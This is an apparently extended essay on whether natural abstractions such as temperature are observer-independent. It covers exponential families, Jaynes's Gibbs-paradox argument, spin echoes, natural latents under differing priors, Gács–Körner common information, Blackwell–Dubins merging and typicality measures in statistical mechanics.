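Another of Wentworth's reasons for liking these distributions comes from statistics. If you make $n$ independent measurements from the same distribution $p(x|\theta)$, with an unknown parameter $\theta$, a sufficient statistic is a function of the data that keeps all the information in the data about $\theta$. For normally distributed measurements, the mean and standard deviation are enough, however many measurements you have. Most families of distributions don't allow such a short summary. With the Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve with very heavy tails, you have to keep practically every measurement.

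The Koopman–Pitman–Darmois theorem, which dates from the 1930s, identifies the convenient families. Assume that the density is smooth and that the range of possible measurements doesn't depend on $\theta$. Then a sufficient statistic can stay the same size as $n$ grows only if the family has the form

$$p(x|\theta) = h(x)\,e^{\,\eta(\theta)\cdot T(x) - A(\theta)},$$

where $T(x)$ is a fixed list of numbers computed from a single measurement. (The condition on the range matters. For measurements spread uniformly between 0 and $\theta$, the largest one is a sufficient statistic by itself, although that family doesn't have this form.) Statisticians call this an exponential family, and the summary is the sum of $T(x)$ over the measurements. The canonical distribution is an example, with $T(x)$ as the energy. To estimate the temperature from the energies of a million molecules, you can throw away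 everything except their total.

Maximising entropy under constraints on averages always produces an exponential family. On AXRP, Wentworth took the theorem as a hint that we should use these distributions wherever natural abstractions exist, since an abstraction is a small summary of a lot of detail. The original theorem only covers repeated independent measurements of one thing, so he extended it to causal graphs, with some extra conditions. One could constrain a distribution in many ways, and he said he didn't know why constraints on averages turn up so often, only that they lead to the distributions that allow good summaries.

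The statistician Cosma Shalizi is much more skeptical. His online notebook page *Maximum Entropy Methods (MaxEnt)* (2006) points out that many distributions met in practice don't belong to exponential families. Reducing the data to a few chosen statistics rules out every model in which those statistics aren't sufficient. Ruling out those models may be reasonable for a gas, but it isn't logically necessary.

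The theorem also concerns an observer who doesn't know $\theta$. If $\theta$ is a temperature and the observer already knows it, there is nothing left to estimate, so an empty summary is as good as any other.

### Two kinds of argon

Jaynes (1965), in *Gibbs vs Boltzmann Entropies*, accepted that his approach makes entropy "anthropomorphic". His example is a crystal of Rochelle salt. One set of experiments uses temperature, pressure and volume as the variables, and another uses temperature, strain and electric polarisation. Each set of variables has its own entropy function. Jaynes says it is meaningless to ask for the entropy of the crystal until somebody has chosen the variables.

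*The Gibbs Paradox* (Jaynes, 1992) pushed the point further with a puzzle that J. Willard Gibbs discussed in the 1870s. Half a mole of gas sits on each side of a partition, at the same temperature and pressure, and somebody removes the partition. If the two gases are different, the entropy rises by $R\ln 2$ (where $R$ is the gas constant), or about 5.8 joules per kelvin, which is one bit per molecule. If the gases are the same, the entropy doesn't rise. The increase doesn't depend on how different the gases are, so even a minute difference produces the full bit per molecule.

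Jaynes then imagines two kinds of argon, A1 and A2, that are identical except that A2 can pass through an undiscovered element called Whifnium and A1 can't. Chemists who don't know of Whifnium say that mixing the two leaves the entropy unchanged, and all their predictions are correct. After Whifnium is discovered, chemists can replace the partition with a Whifnium piston. A2 passes through it, while A1 pushes it and does work. With a second piston, made of an element that lets only A1 through, they can extract about 1,700 joules at room temperature, the amount expected from an entropy increase of $R\ln 2$.

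If the successors let the gases mix without using their pistons, every atom may follow exactly the path it would have followed a century earlier, yet they record an entropy increase where their predecessors recorded none. Jaynes concludes that two experimenters can assign different entropies to the same microstate without either being wrong. He adds that the difference has real consequences, as shown by the work the successors can extract with their pistons. He compares this to fishing, where the number of fish you catch is an objective fact but depends on what you know about fish.

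Others have supported this position. Grad (1961) blamed much of the confusion about entropy on the belief, "possibly theological in origin", that there is only one entropy. McGlynn (2025) endorsed Jaynes's treatment of the paradox as logically consistent.

Jaynes exempts energy, which he regards as a real property of the microstate, but it isn't obvious that temperature is exempt too. In the derivation above, $\beta$ was a multiplier in an observer's optimisation problem. Fruit of Preterition's *Thermodynamics as Approximate Bayesian Inference*, a long blog essay, accordingly calls temperature a parameter of our probability distribution, not a property of the system. On this view, someone who knew the exact microstate could not assign the gas a temperature unless it was in its lowest-energy state.

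### A gas whose temperature you already know

The same thing happens to natural latents. A constant counts as a mediator, if a poor one, and its error is the whole of $I(X_1;X_2)$. Wentworth and Lorell's theorem that mediators determine redundant variables then gives, for any natural latent $\Lambda$,

$$H(\Lambda) \;\leq\; I(X_1;X_2) + 2\epsilon_{red}.$$

So a natural latent can't hold more bits than the parts share under $P$, apart from the error term.

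In the earlier example, somebody heated a box of gas to 20°C or 80°C on a coin toss. Three observers of the same gas can differ on how much information two distant chunks share, because they know different amounts about the temperature. For an observer who didn't see the coin, the chunks share about 1 bit, and the temperature is a natural latent that contains it. For an observer who glimpsed the coin and is 90% sure of 80°C, they share 0.47 bits. The person who set the heater knows the temperature, so for him the chunks are independent and share no information, and the only natural latent is a constant, or something close to one.

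The chunks are independent for him because the canonical distribution factorises once $\beta$ is known: $e^{-\beta(E_1+E_2)} = e^{-\beta E_1}e^{-\beta E_2}$. If he instead knew the exact total energy, the chunks would be slightly dependent, as the die rolls are when their exact frequencies are known. Fruit of Preterition points out that this dependence exists only in the observer's reasoning and isn't a physical interaction between the particles.

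Wentworth and Lorell introduce their gas example "through a Bayesian lens", with a prior that leaves the temperature open, so they don't consider an observer who knows the temperature because he set the heater. Their guarantee that agents can translate each other's latents doesn't cover this observer and one who doesn't know the temperature, because the two make different predictions about the chunks of gas.

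This result is odd, because the man who set the heater has the concept of temperature. One fix is to let $P$ describe someone who hasn't yet looked at the box, since we apply the same concept to many boxes. I think this is the right way to apply the theorem to gases. But it makes the abstraction depend on which range of boxes we consider and how probable each temperature is. Even then, temperature would not be a useful latent in a warehouse where every box is always at exactly 20°C.

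### Clusters in thingspace

Everyday categories run into the same difficulty. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist whose essays popularised Jaynes among alignment researchers, holds that probability is in the mind. A coin under somebody's hand is already heads or tails, and the probability of 1/2 describes the uncertainty of a person who can't see it. Yudkowsky also argues that good categories have boundaries drawn around regions of unusually high probability density in "thingspace", a space in which every object is a point and every property is a dimension.

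Wentworth used this picture on AXRP when Filan asked whether a whale is a fish. A whale sits near the edge of the fish cluster and also belongs with the mammals, so the clusters have no sharp borders. But the average fish and the main ways fish vary can still be well defined.

One of Yudkowsky's readers objected that defining categories by density in thingspace requires an objective probability distribution and an objective way to choose the dimensions. Otherwise everyone could have their own density in their own thingspace, and nobody's categories would carve reality at its joints. The objection is a good one, because if probabilities express an observer's ignorance, then which regions have high density depends on the observer.

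The same reader thought that some categories are nonetheless better than others, because they support predictions. All the cows you have seen had four legs and lived in the last hundred years or so, but only the number of legs is a good guide to future cows. This is a reason to believe that something outside the mind constrains the density, though it doesn't tell us what.

### Information that came back

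Wentworth could reply that knowledge of the temperature is irrelevant, because his argument from chaos is about microscopic details that every observer loses. The spin echo, an experiment that Erwin Hahn reported in 1950, shows that it can be hard to tell whether information has been lost.

The nuclei in Hahn's samples behave like tiny magnets that rotate in a magnetic field. A radio pulse lines them up, which produces a measurable magnetisation. Because the field is slightly uneven, the nuclei rotate at slightly different speeds and fan out in all directions, and the magnetisation disappears. In the simplest version of the experiment, a second pulse at time $\tau$ reflects every angle. A nucleus that rotates faster than average by $\omega$ is ahead by $\omega\tau$, and the pulse puts it behind by $\omega\tau$. It makes up the difference in a further time $\tau$, and so does every other nucleus.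 At time $2\tau$ they all line up again and the magnetisation returns.

Jaynes calls this almost magical for anyone who knows only that the magnetisation was zero. They would treat the nuclei's directions as random and expect nothing to happen. The experimenter, who knows the history, uses a distribution in which each nucleus's direction depends on its speed, and predicts the echo. If a coin toss had decided whether to send the first pulse, the magnetisation would carry about 1 bit about the coin at the start, none just before the second pulse, and about 1 bit again at $2\tau$, so a real material can behave like the dial with four quadrants.

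The echo doesn't refute Wentworth's claim about gases. The nuclei drift out of phase at a steady rate, so one simple operation brings them back, whereas errors in a gas grow exponentially and nobody knows of a pulse that would reverse them. Even the nuclear echo weakens as $\tau$ grows, because the nuclei disturb one another. But an observer in 1949 who watched the magnetisation vanish could easily have concluded that no feasible observer would ever recover it.

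### The energy is there whoever looks

Many physicists would say that bringing in observers confuses a quantity with our knowledge of it. The energy of a gas, for example, is a function of its microstate, whether or not anyone knows its value. *Gibbs and Boltzmann Entropy in Classical and Quantum Mechanics* (2019) defends a similar view of entropy. The Gibbs entropy is a property of a probability distribution. An individual system has a Boltzmann entropy, which is the logarithm of the volume of the macrostate containing the system's microstate. The two entropies nearly agree for a large system in equilibrium. They can differ out of equilibrium, and the paper argues that thermodynamics then concerns the Boltzmann entropy.

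This reply shows that both chunks of gas would give the heater's owner the same thermometer reading, even though he learns nothing from it. But it can't distinguish the energy from other functions of the microstate. The number of molecules whose speed rounds to a prime doesn't depend on the observer either. Energy is special because distant chunks are independent given the energy, and independence is a condition on $P$.

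Boltzmann entropy, the logarithm of a macrostate's volume, also requires a choice of macrostates, and Jaynes uses the same formula. On his account, the two generations of chemists put the same microstate in different macrostates, which have different volumes. The mathematician Arnold Neumaier objects in *Entropy and knowledge* that two adequate models of a system always have the same entropy, which would make the older chemists' model inadequate. But their model correctly predicts every experiment that doesn't involve the new pistons, so whether it is adequate depends on which experiments it is meant to predict.

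### Measured facts as constraints

The average energy in Jaynes's derivation is also a fact about the gas. Somebody measures it, and a commenter on *The Principle of Maximum Entropy* notes that the choice to constrain energy comes from physics. So perhaps the canonical distribution just reflects what was measured.

However, Jaynes's constraint is weaker than the measurement it represents. If you measure the energy and get $U$, Bayes's rule tells you to rule out every microstate whose energy differs from $U$ by more than the instrument's error. Jaynes's constraint only requires the energy to be $U$ on average. *Fruit of Preterition* compares using this constraint to seeing that the sky is blue and merely becoming less confident that it is green. The difference hardly matters for a gas, because with $10^{22}$ molecules the canonical distribution keeps the energy within roughly one part in $10^{11}$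 of its average. It matters a great deal for some random networks that Shalizi describes in *Maximum Entropy Methods (MaxEnt)*. Their distribution can have two peaks with the average in between, so the model makes the value you observed extremely improbable.

Shalizi prefers an older derivation, which goes back to Boltzmann and mentions nobody's information. Take a small system inside a large environment, with a fixed total energy $E$, and assume that probability is proportional to volume. If the system is in a state with energy $E_i$, the environment has $E - E_i$ left. Call the volume of environment states with that energy $V(E - E_i)$. Since $E_i$ is tiny compared with $E$,

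$$\ln V(E-E_i) \approx \ln V(E) - \beta E_i, \qquad \beta = \frac{d\ln V}{dE},$$

and so $p_i \propto e^{-\beta E_i}$, as before. This is a real gain for anyone who wants temperature to be a property of matter, because $\beta$ now measures how fast the environment's available volume grows with its energy. But the derivation starts from the assumption that probability goes with volume, and no measurement of the energy establishes that.

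Shalizi also argues against identifying entropy with ignorance. Reversible dynamics keeps the entropy of an observer's distribution constant, while each observation lowers it on average, since $H(X|Y)$ is never greater than $H(X)$. In *The Backwards Arrow of Time of the Coherently Bayesian Statistical Mechanic*, he concludes that for an observer who keeps watching a gas and updates by Bayes's rule, entropy should on average never rise, whereas under the second law of thermodynamics it never falls. *The Bayesian Second Law of Thermodynamics* (2015) avoids this conflict by tracking the cross entropy, $-\sum_x q(x)\log p(x)$, where $p$ is the distribution without the measurement and $q$ is the distribution updated on it. The cross entropy stays constant in a closed system and increases in an open one. This restores an arrow of time, but for a different quantity from the observer's uncertainty.

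Jaynes's solution is to measure entropy by what an experimenter can control. Suppose that setting the macrovariables confines the initial microstate to a region of volume $W_0$. The dynamics carries this region to another of the same volume. If the experiment reliably ends in one macrostate, all of this final region must fit inside it, so the macrostate must have a volume of at least $W_0$. Hence entropy can't decrease in any reproducible experiment of this kind. The argument doesn't depend on anyone's beliefs, but $W_0$ still depends on the experimenter, because finer controls would make it smaller.

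### Ignorance that everyone shares

Wentworth answers that every feasible observer is ignorant of the same relevant things, based on the arguments from size and chaos. If so, it might seem not to matter that the probabilities express ignorance.

The ignorance that all feasible observers share supports mediation, which is one half of the definition of a natural latent. The chunks are independent given the temperature because nobody can follow the individual molecules. But the claim that temperature is a non-trivial latent depends on ignorance that is easy to remove. The temperature carries information only for people who don't already know it, and anyone with a thermometer can measure it.

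The reply also replaces one observer with a class of observers, and the class needs a boundary. In the cases of Jaynes's chemists and Hahn's experiment, the boundary moves when somebody invents a new technique. Jaynes expects this to go on indefinitely. In his story, a still better-informed experimenter knows that A2 is a mixture of two gases, and can fool people who know only about A1 and A2 into thinking they have seen a violation of the second law. One could try to set the boundary using physical limits on memory and measurement, which would at least make it independent of current technology.

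A property that involves a class of observers can still be objective. Solubility, for example, is a relation between salt and water, but it is not a matter of opinion. Temperature might similarly be natural for observers of a certain physical kind. That would suit the natural abstraction hypothesis, which is about a wide range of observers, but this claim is weaker than Wentworth's statement that the short list of useful parameters is a property of the physical gas.

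Even this weaker claim requires more than shared ignorance, because two observers who can't tell the same microstates apart may still weight them differently. Jaynes's rule gives them the same weights only if both adopt it, constrain the same quantities, and agree on which states to treat as equally probable before they know anything.

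## Do agents with different priors find the same summaries?

Wentworth and Lorell's translatability theorem avoids this problem by assuming that the two agents already make the same predictions about $X_1$ and $X_2$, though they may disagree about everything else. It also assumes that they divide what they observe into $X_1$ and $X_2$ in the same way, which Wentworth and Lorell flag as crucial. The theorem then guarantees that one agent's natural latent is a function of any mediator the other agent uses.

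The result behind the theorem, that every mediator determines every redundant variable, concerns a single distribution, so each agent can apply it to their own even if the two distributions differ. However, a latent that meets the conditions under one agent's distribution may fail them under the other's.

### Four agents and a pair of numbers

Suppose $X_1$ and $X_2$ each take a value from 1 to 4. Call {1, 2} the low block and {3, 4} the high block. Four agents have different priors over the sixteen possible pairs.

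Alice is certain that both numbers come from the same block. She considers the blocks equally likely and the numbers independent and uniform within a block, so she gives each of the eight same-block pairs probability 1/8. Either number reveals the block, and someone who knows the block learns nothing about one number from the other. The block is therefore an exact natural latent, and its entropy is 1 bit.

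Bob allows the same eight pairs, but he thinks the two numbers are equal with probability 0.9 within a block. Either number still reveals the block. But each number is now good evidence about the other even for someone who knows the block, so mediation fails by $1 - h(0.1) = 0.53$ bits, where $h(p)$ is the entropy of a yes-or-no question whose answer is yes with probability $p$.

Carol (not the owner of the coin) starts with Alice's distribution but moves 1% of the probability evenly onto the eight mixed-block pairs. If we define the latent as the block of $X_1$, it still mediates exactly. But $X_2$ gives the wrong block 1% of the time, so redundancy fails by $h(0.01) \approx 0.08$ bits.

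Dan agrees with Alice about what happens within each block, but gives the low block probability 0.999. For him, the block still satisfies both conditions exactly, but it carries only $h(0.001) = 0.011$ bits. A constant would be almost as good a summary for Dan, since it satisfies redundancy exactly and mediation to within the same 0.011 bits.

| Agent | Bits in the block | Mediation error | Redundancy error | $I(X_1;X_2)$ |
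|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Bob | 1 | 0.53 | 0 | 1.53 |
| Carol | 1 | 0 | 0.08 | 0.92 |
| Dan | 0.011 | 0 | 0 | 0.011 |

Bob rules out every pair that Alice rules out, so he too is certain that the two numbers give the same block. Any mediator that Bob uses must therefore determine the block, even though he and Alice make different predictions. Bob can always work out what Alice means by "low" and "high", but her latent doesn't contain all the information he needs.

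Bob has no perfect latent. If he uses $X_1$ itself, mediation holds exactly, but he can't fully recover $X_1$ from $X_2$, so redundancy fails by 0.47 bits, slightly less than the block's error of 0.53. *Two classical answers to what do two variables share* (2026) works out the simplest exact mediator for a fair bit and a copy with 10% noise, which is Bob's situation within each block. This mediator carries 0.87 bits, although the two bits share only 0.53. Adding the one bit that identifies the block, Bob's simplest exact mediator carries 1.87 bits, more than the 1.53 his two numbers share.

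How the agents divide the observables matters just as much. Suppose another agent has the same distribution as Alice, but puts both numbers' blocks in one part and their positions within those blocks (first or second) in the other. Under this distribution the two parts are independent, so the only exact natural latent between them is a constant. Regions of space are an obvious way to divide up a gas, but that choice doesn't come from the theorem.

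### What is possible and how likely it is

Exact redundancy doesn't depend on how likely the possible pairs are. This can be seen in a diagram that lists the values of $X_1$ in one column and the values of $X_2$ in another, with a line between two values if the pair has positive probability. A variable that can be computed with certainty from either side must stay the same along every line, so it has a single value on each connected piece of the diagram. The largest such variable is the label of the connected piece. It is called the Gács–Körner common part, after Péter Gács and János Körner, who studied it in 1973, and its entropy is the Gács–Körner common information.

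Alice and Bob draw the same diagram, with one piece for each block, so they have the same common part. Dan has it too, but its entropy depends on the weights of the blocks and is much smaller for him. Carol's extra lines join the two pieces, so her common information is zero.

Gács and Körner proved a stronger result, which lets the two sides use long runs of independent draws and requires only that the errors become negligible per draw. *A short proof of the Gács-Körner theorem* (Csirmaz, 2023) explains that even then, the two sides can extract common information only if the diagram falls into separate blocks. They can extract all of the mutual information only if the variables are also independent within each block. Alice and Dan meet both conditions, Bob fails the second, and Carol fails the first.

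Csirmaz's proof represents every possible latent $Z$ as a point with three coordinates: $I(X_1;Z|X_2)$, $I(X_2;Z|X_1)$ and $I(X_1;X_2|Z)$. The first two are the errors in the weaker, "stochastic" form of redundancy, and the third is the mediation error. All three are zero for an exact latent. If a distribution has no exact latent, then its latents can't get arbitrarily close to zero on all three either, so Bob and Carol each face a minimum error whichever latent they choose.

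The exact common part is useless for comparing real agents, because almost nobody rules anything out completely. *Some new insights into information decomposition in complex systems* (2015) points out that a few lines of tiny total probability can reduce the common information from a large value to zero. Carol's 1% does this, and so would a billionth of a percent. The approximate definition handles her case much better, because it gives an error of 0.08 bits and leaves her with a nearly natural latent.

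Mediation depends only on the probabilities within each block, which must be a product of one factor for each number. The two blocks can have any weights, which is why the block works for both Alice and Dan. A distribution over the eight same-block pairs has seven free parameters, while one that satisfies mediation has five. If each block contained a thousand values instead of two, these counts would be 1,999,999 and 3,997. So agents who agree on what is possible still need to agree on a lot more before they share an exact natural latent.

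If Alice and Dan were modeling a gas, they would disagree about how likely each temperature is. This would change how many bits the temperature carries but not whether it mediates. Alice and Bob would disagree about how the molecules behave at a given temperature, which could prevent the temperature from mediating.

We can also think of Alice and Dan as giving different weights to the same two hypotheses, one for each block. *A Robust Natural Latent Over A Mixed Distribution* (2024) proves that if a latent is approximately natural under a mixture of hypotheses, and small changes in the weights don't change its errors, then it is also approximately natural under each hypothesis alone. But a latent that is natural under each hypothesis may not be natural under the mixture. For example, a constant is a natural latent for a gas known to be at 20°C and for one known to be at 80°C, but not for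 a gas that could be at either temperature.

The step from stochastic to deterministic natural latents, at least, works whichever prior an agent starts with. In 2025, Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood found a gap in the first proof, which used an approximation that fails for distributions with nearly all of their weight on one outcome. Lorell's later proof, in *Redux stochastic natural latent implies deterministic* (2026), covers these distributions too, with a constant factor of 1,771. Contributors soon reduced this factor to 96 and have shown that it can't be below 1.948.

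### How far apart can two priors be?

A simple bound shows how much disagreement redundancy can survive. Suppose that Bob never gives any outcome more than $c$ times the probability that Alice gives it. Let $E$ be the set of outcomes in which somebody who sees only $X_2$ gets the latent wrong. Then

$$P_B(E) = \sum_{x\in E} P_B(x) \;\leq\; \sum_{x\in E} c\,P_A(x) = c\,P_A(E),$$

so the probability of failing to recover the latent grows by a factor of at most $c$. If an agent never exceeds Carol's probabilities by more than a factor of five, for example, $X_2$ gives the wrong block at most 5% of the time.

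For a gas, this bound allows priors to differ enormously. Under the canonical distribution, the chance that the energy of a chunk of $10^{20}$ molecules at room temperature indicates a temperature more than a degree off is below $10^{-10^{14}}$. Another agent could make some microstates $10^{10^{13}}$ times as likely and would still be practically certain to read the right temperature from the chunk. But the bound doesn't cover every prior. An agent who is certain of one particular microstate, in which one end of the box happens to be hot, gives that microstate far more than $10^{10^{13}}$ times its canonical probability.

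Mediation is more fragile. Wentworth and Lorell prove in an appendix that if a latent mediates exactly under Alice's distribution, its mediation error under Bob's is at most the Kullback–Leibler divergence of Bob's distribution from Alice's. That divergence is at most $\log_2 c$. In the example, $c$ is 1.8, so the bound is 0.85 bits, and the actual error is 0.53 bits. A bound of this size is small for a latent that holds thousands of bits but large for a latent that holds only one.

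The appendix result also requires Alice's latent to satisfy the condition exactly. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (2024) gives an example in which tiny errors allow two agents to have very different latents. A channel takes in a million random bits and puts out a million bits. One agent is nearly certain that the output copies the input, and the other is nearly certain that the two are independent. Each gives the other's hypothesis a probability of about $2^{-50}$, so the divergence between their distributions is about 50 bits in either direction. But the input is a natural latent for the first agent and a constant is one for the second, both with errors of about a billionth of a bit, so the two latents differ by a million bits.

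The bound on redundancy doesn't help here. The second agent assigns some outcomes about $2^{50}$ times the probability that the first does. The first agent expects to misread the input from the output with probability $2^{-50}$, and multiplying the two numbers gives 1. Wentworth and Lorell accept that their theorem isn't always robust when the agents agree only approximately.

Some readers of the post doubted that this was a defect. A short paper with one decisive experiment can change how a whole field thinks about the brain, so perhaps 50 bits of evidence should be able to change an agent's abstractions. This seems right. The two agents disagree about almost everything that matters in this channel, and the divergence is small only because neither has completely ruled out the other's view. A better measure of their disagreement is the total variation distance, the largest difference between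 the probabilities they give any one event. For the event "the output equals the input", one agent's probability is almost 1 and the other's is almost 0, so the distance is close to its maximum of 1.

If the total variation distance is a small $\delta$, the two errors change by at most roughly $\delta$ times the number of bits in the observables. With a million bits and $\delta = 10^{-9}$, this bound is about a thousandth of a bit, so agents this close would share their approximate natural latents. But the full microstate of a gas takes more than $10^{23}$ bits, so the bound is useful there only if the agents agree almost perfectly.

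### Does evidence bring the priors together?

Agents who start with different priors might come to agree by looking at the same data. Two classical theorems support this.

The first is due to Bruno de Finetti, an Italian mathematician who thought that all probability was degree of belief. An agent regards a sequence of coin flips as exchangeable if the order makes no difference to the probability of a given set of results. De Finetti proved that for an endless exchangeable sequence there is always a distribution $\mu$ over numbers $\theta$ between 0 and 1 such that the probability of any particular $n$ flips with $k$ heads is

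$$P(x_1,\dots,x_n) = \int_0^1 \theta^k(1-\theta)^{n-k}\,d\mu(\theta).$$

The agent reasons exactly as if the coin had an unknown bias $\theta$ and the flips were independent given $\theta$, even if it doesn't believe that such a bias exists.

Any two agents who regard the flips as exchangeable have the same mediator, whatever their $\mu$, and both can estimate it from the frequency of heads in a long batch. This is the most encouraging result for natural abstractions when agents have different priors, because they only need to agree that the flips are symmetric in this sense to share the latent.

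The fit isn't perfect, however much data there is. *Approximate natural latents have exact prices* (2026) considers two equally long runs of rolls of a biased die. Adding the second run doubles the data, which halves the variance of an estimate of the bias and adds $\tfrac12\log_2 2$, or half a bit, of information about it. One run therefore leaves out about half a bit of what both runs reveal about the bias, however long they are. This matters less as the runs grow, because longer runs share more information. For a coin with a uniform prior, two runs of a million flips share about 9 bits.

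De Finetti's theorem also requires the sequence to be infinite or extendable without limit. If an urn holds one red ball and one black ball and both are drawn, the order doesn't affect the probabilities, but the second ball is always the opposite color from the first, and no mixture of independent draws behaves like that. The chunks of a gas whose exact total energy is known depend on one another in a similar way, though far more weakly. Exchangeability is also a claim about $P$. The symmetry of a coin doesn't imply exchangeability, and an agent who suspects that somebody has arranged the flips in a pattern won't accept it.

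The second theorem, which David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962 in *Merging of Opinions with Increasing Information*, doesn't assume exchangeability. Suppose two agents watch the same endless sequence of observations, update by Bayes's rule, and initially assign probability zero to the same events, including events about the whole sequence. Then both agents are certain that the total variation distance between their forecasts of the entire future will shrink to zero.

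Suppose one agent starts with a uniform prior over a coin's bias. Another starts out believing the coin is roughly fair, as strongly as if she had already seen 50 heads in 100 flips. After 700 heads in 1,000 flips, the first agent gives heads on the next flip a probability of 0.700, and the second gives it 0.682. After 70,000 heads in 100,000 flips, their probabilities are 0.7000 and 0.6998. A third agent who was certain from the start that the coin was fair would still give 0.5.

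Alice and Bob can fail this condition even though they allow exactly the same eight pairs on a single draw. Suppose they watch repeated draws, and each treats the draws as independent and is certain of their own weights. Alice is then certain that the two numbers will be equal in half of the draws in the long run, while Bob is certain that they will be equal in 90%. Each rules out the long-run frequency that the other expects, so they will never agree.

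Alice and Bob need only a little doubt about their own weights to end up agreeing. Suppose that Alice gives Bob's weights a 1% chance and Bob is right. Each draw then gives her an average of 0.53 bits of evidence for his weights, so she typically reaches even odds after about a dozen draws and odds of several hundred to one after thirty. This 0.53 bits is also the mediation error of her latent under Bob's distribution, because Alice's distribution is what Bob's would be if the numbers were independent within each block. If the error were larger, she would typically need fewer draws to favor his weights.

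This only works if Alice can see the numbers. If their instrument reports only the blocks, she and Bob expect the same readings, both low or both high with equal probability, and they will never discover that they disagree about the numbers, however many readings they take. Observers of a gas are in much the same position. They can settle a disagreement about pressures and temperatures with a gauge and a thermometer, but most of the detail in their priors about the molecules makes no difference to anything they will measure.

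Evidence that removes the disagreement can also remove the latent, because once both observers have measured the temperature, it carries almost no information for either of them. To agree on a distribution in which temperature is still uncertain, they have to learn from many boxes and agree on which boxes count as similar.

The Blackwell–Dubins theorem also concerns only whether the agents agree with each other, not whether they are right. "Certain" in its conclusion means probability 1 under the agents' own priors. There can still be infinite histories on which their forecasts never converge, as long as both agents give the set of those histories probability zero. The theorem does not rule out that the actual history is one of them.

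## Can "almost all initial conditions" take the place of probability?

The Blackwell–Dubins theorem excludes some histories because both agents give them probability zero. One can also exclude exceptions without mentioning agents, by arguing that they take up hardly any of the space of microstates. Ludwig Boltzmann did so in 1877, after Josef Loschmidt had objected that reversible laws allow entropy to fall as well as rise. He replied that nobody can prove that every initial state of a gas leads to a uniform one, only that the number of initial states that do is "infinitely larger" than the number that don't (quoted in Hubert 2023, *The History of Moral Certainty as the Pre-History of Typicality*).

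If "almost all initial conditions" can take the place of probability, the theorems about natural abstractions could rest on the sizes of sets of microstates, which don't depend on what anyone knows.

### How much room equilibrium takes up

For a gas of $N$ molecules in a box, the energy surface is the set of all microstates with a given total energy. Confining every molecule to the left half of the box halves the room each one has, so lifting that restriction multiplies the available volume by $2^N$. On this basis, Goldstein estimates in *Boltzmann's Approach to Statistical Mechanics* that for $10^{20}$ molecules, all the microstates visibly out of equilibrium together make up only about $10^{-10^{20}}$ of the energy surface.

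The remaining microstates are also very close to uniform. Count 1 for each molecule in the left half and 0 for each molecule in the right half. If we ignore the forces between molecules, each value takes up half the volume whatever the other molecules are doing, so the counts add up just as fair coin tosses do. Each has variance 1/4, their sum has variance $N/4$, and the fraction of molecules on the left has variance $1/(4N)$ and standard deviation

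$$\frac{1}{2\sqrt{N}}.$$

This is 0.05 for 100 molecules and $5 \times 10^{-11}$ for $10^{20}$ molecules. By Hoeffding's inequality, the fraction for $N$ molecules differs from one half by more than $\delta$ in at most $2e^{-2N\delta^2}$ of the volume. With $10^{20}$ molecules and a $\delta$ of one in a million, this bound is less than $10^{-86{,}000{,}000}$.

Likewise, in nearly every microstate on the energy surface, the actual spread of molecular speeds is very close to the Maxwell–Boltzmann distribution. The formula then describes a single gas rather than somebody's predictions about it. Wentworth needs this for the short list of useful parameters to be a property of the gas.

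The calculation assumed that molecules don't interact. Frigg (2010) points out in *Why Typicality Does Not Explain the Approach to Equilibrium* that the usual proof that equilibrium is the largest macrostate also assumes this, and might fail for matter held together by gravity. Reichert (2023) cites in *The Ergodic Hypothesis* Oscar Lanford's 1973 proof that an overwhelmingly large macrostate exists for a large class of realistic systems.

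### What a typicality claim leaves out

Joel Lebowitz revived Boltzmann's approach in the 1990s, and Goldstein gives its rule for when we have explained a phenomenon. Let $E$ be the set of initial conditions that don't lead to the phenomenon. We have explained it if $\mu(E) \ll 1$, where $\mu$ is a suitable measure of size.

Appealing to "almost all initial conditions" is meant to avoid any reference to ignorance. Volchan (2006), in *Probability as typicality*, criticizes textbooks for justifying probability by human limitations, such as our inability to measure every molecule, and proposes treating probability as a way to measure sets of initial conditions. Goldstein calls it "preposterous" that our knowledge of a gas could affect how it behaves. *Grand-Canonical Typicality* (2026) flatly denies that the uniform measure on quantum states expresses a lack of knowledge.

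Volchan illustrates the idea with strings of 200 bits. Fewer than one in a trillion have fewer than 50 or more than 150 ones, so a string of 200 ones is atypical. But every single string makes up the same fraction of the set, so this one is atypical only in its number of ones. The problem is worse in a continuous space, where every microstate belongs to some set of measure zero, such as the set that contains only itself. Barrett, Chen and Lopez-Wild (2026), in *Algorithmic Randomness and Physical Typicality*, conclude that a typical world can't be one that avoids every set of measure zero, since no world does. Anyone who calls a world typical therefore has to say in which respects it is typical.

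The rule also makes no use of intermediate values, and for Goldstein a measure of typicality doesn't even have to be additive. Boltzmann defended his reasoning by remarking that every insurance company relies on probability theory. But an insurer couldn't set a premium knowing only that nearly all houses get through the year without a fire. It would also need to know whether one house in 500 burns down or one in 5,000.

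### Nearly all, by which measure?

A set that is tiny under one measure can be enormous under another. Goldstein asks for a measure that people could have agreed on before they considered the phenomenon, and that is stationary, meaning that the dynamics preserves it. If the measure weren't stationary, the microstates belonging to the same set of histories could make up a negligible part of the space at one time and half of it later. The Liouville measure passes this test.

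The philosopher Itamar Pitowsky tried to derive the measure by counting instead. He defined the size of a set of $n$-bit strings as the number of strings in it divided by $2^n$. Letting $n$ grow gives a measure on infinite strings, and reading each string as a binary number between 0 and 1 turns that measure into ordinary length. Werndl (2013), in *Justifying Typicality Measures of Boltzmannian Statistical Mechanics and Dynamical Systems*, objects that infinitely many other ways of matching strings with numbers lead to different measures.

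Pitowsky's argument also leaves out the dynamics. One of Werndl's examples is the logistic map, which sends $x$ to $4x(1-x)$ at each step. The numbers that land in the top quarter of the unit interval are those that were between 1/4 and 3/4, so a set of length 1/2 moves into a set of length 1/4. This means length is not stationary. The stationary measure mathematicians use has density $1/(\pi\sqrt{x(1-x)})$, and both sets have size 1/3 under it.

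But stationarity doesn't single out one measure. Werndl notes that if nothing ever moves, every measure is stationary. Even when the system does move, more than one measure can be stationary, as with the string of bits that shifts one place to the left at every step. One measure treats the bits as independent tosses of a fair coin, and another treats them as independent tosses of a coin that gives ones 90% of the time. Both are stationary, because every position in the string has the same statistics. Strings with at least 850 ones in their first 1,000 places make up more than 99.999% of all strings by the second measure, but a fraction of less than $10^{-117}$ by the first. Strings in which the long-run share of ones is 90% have measure 1 by the second measure and 0 by the first, and the reverse is true for strings with a share of 50%.

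There are even stationary measures under which no information is lost, such as one that gives a weight of 1/15 to each of the 15 shifts of a string that repeats every 15 bits.

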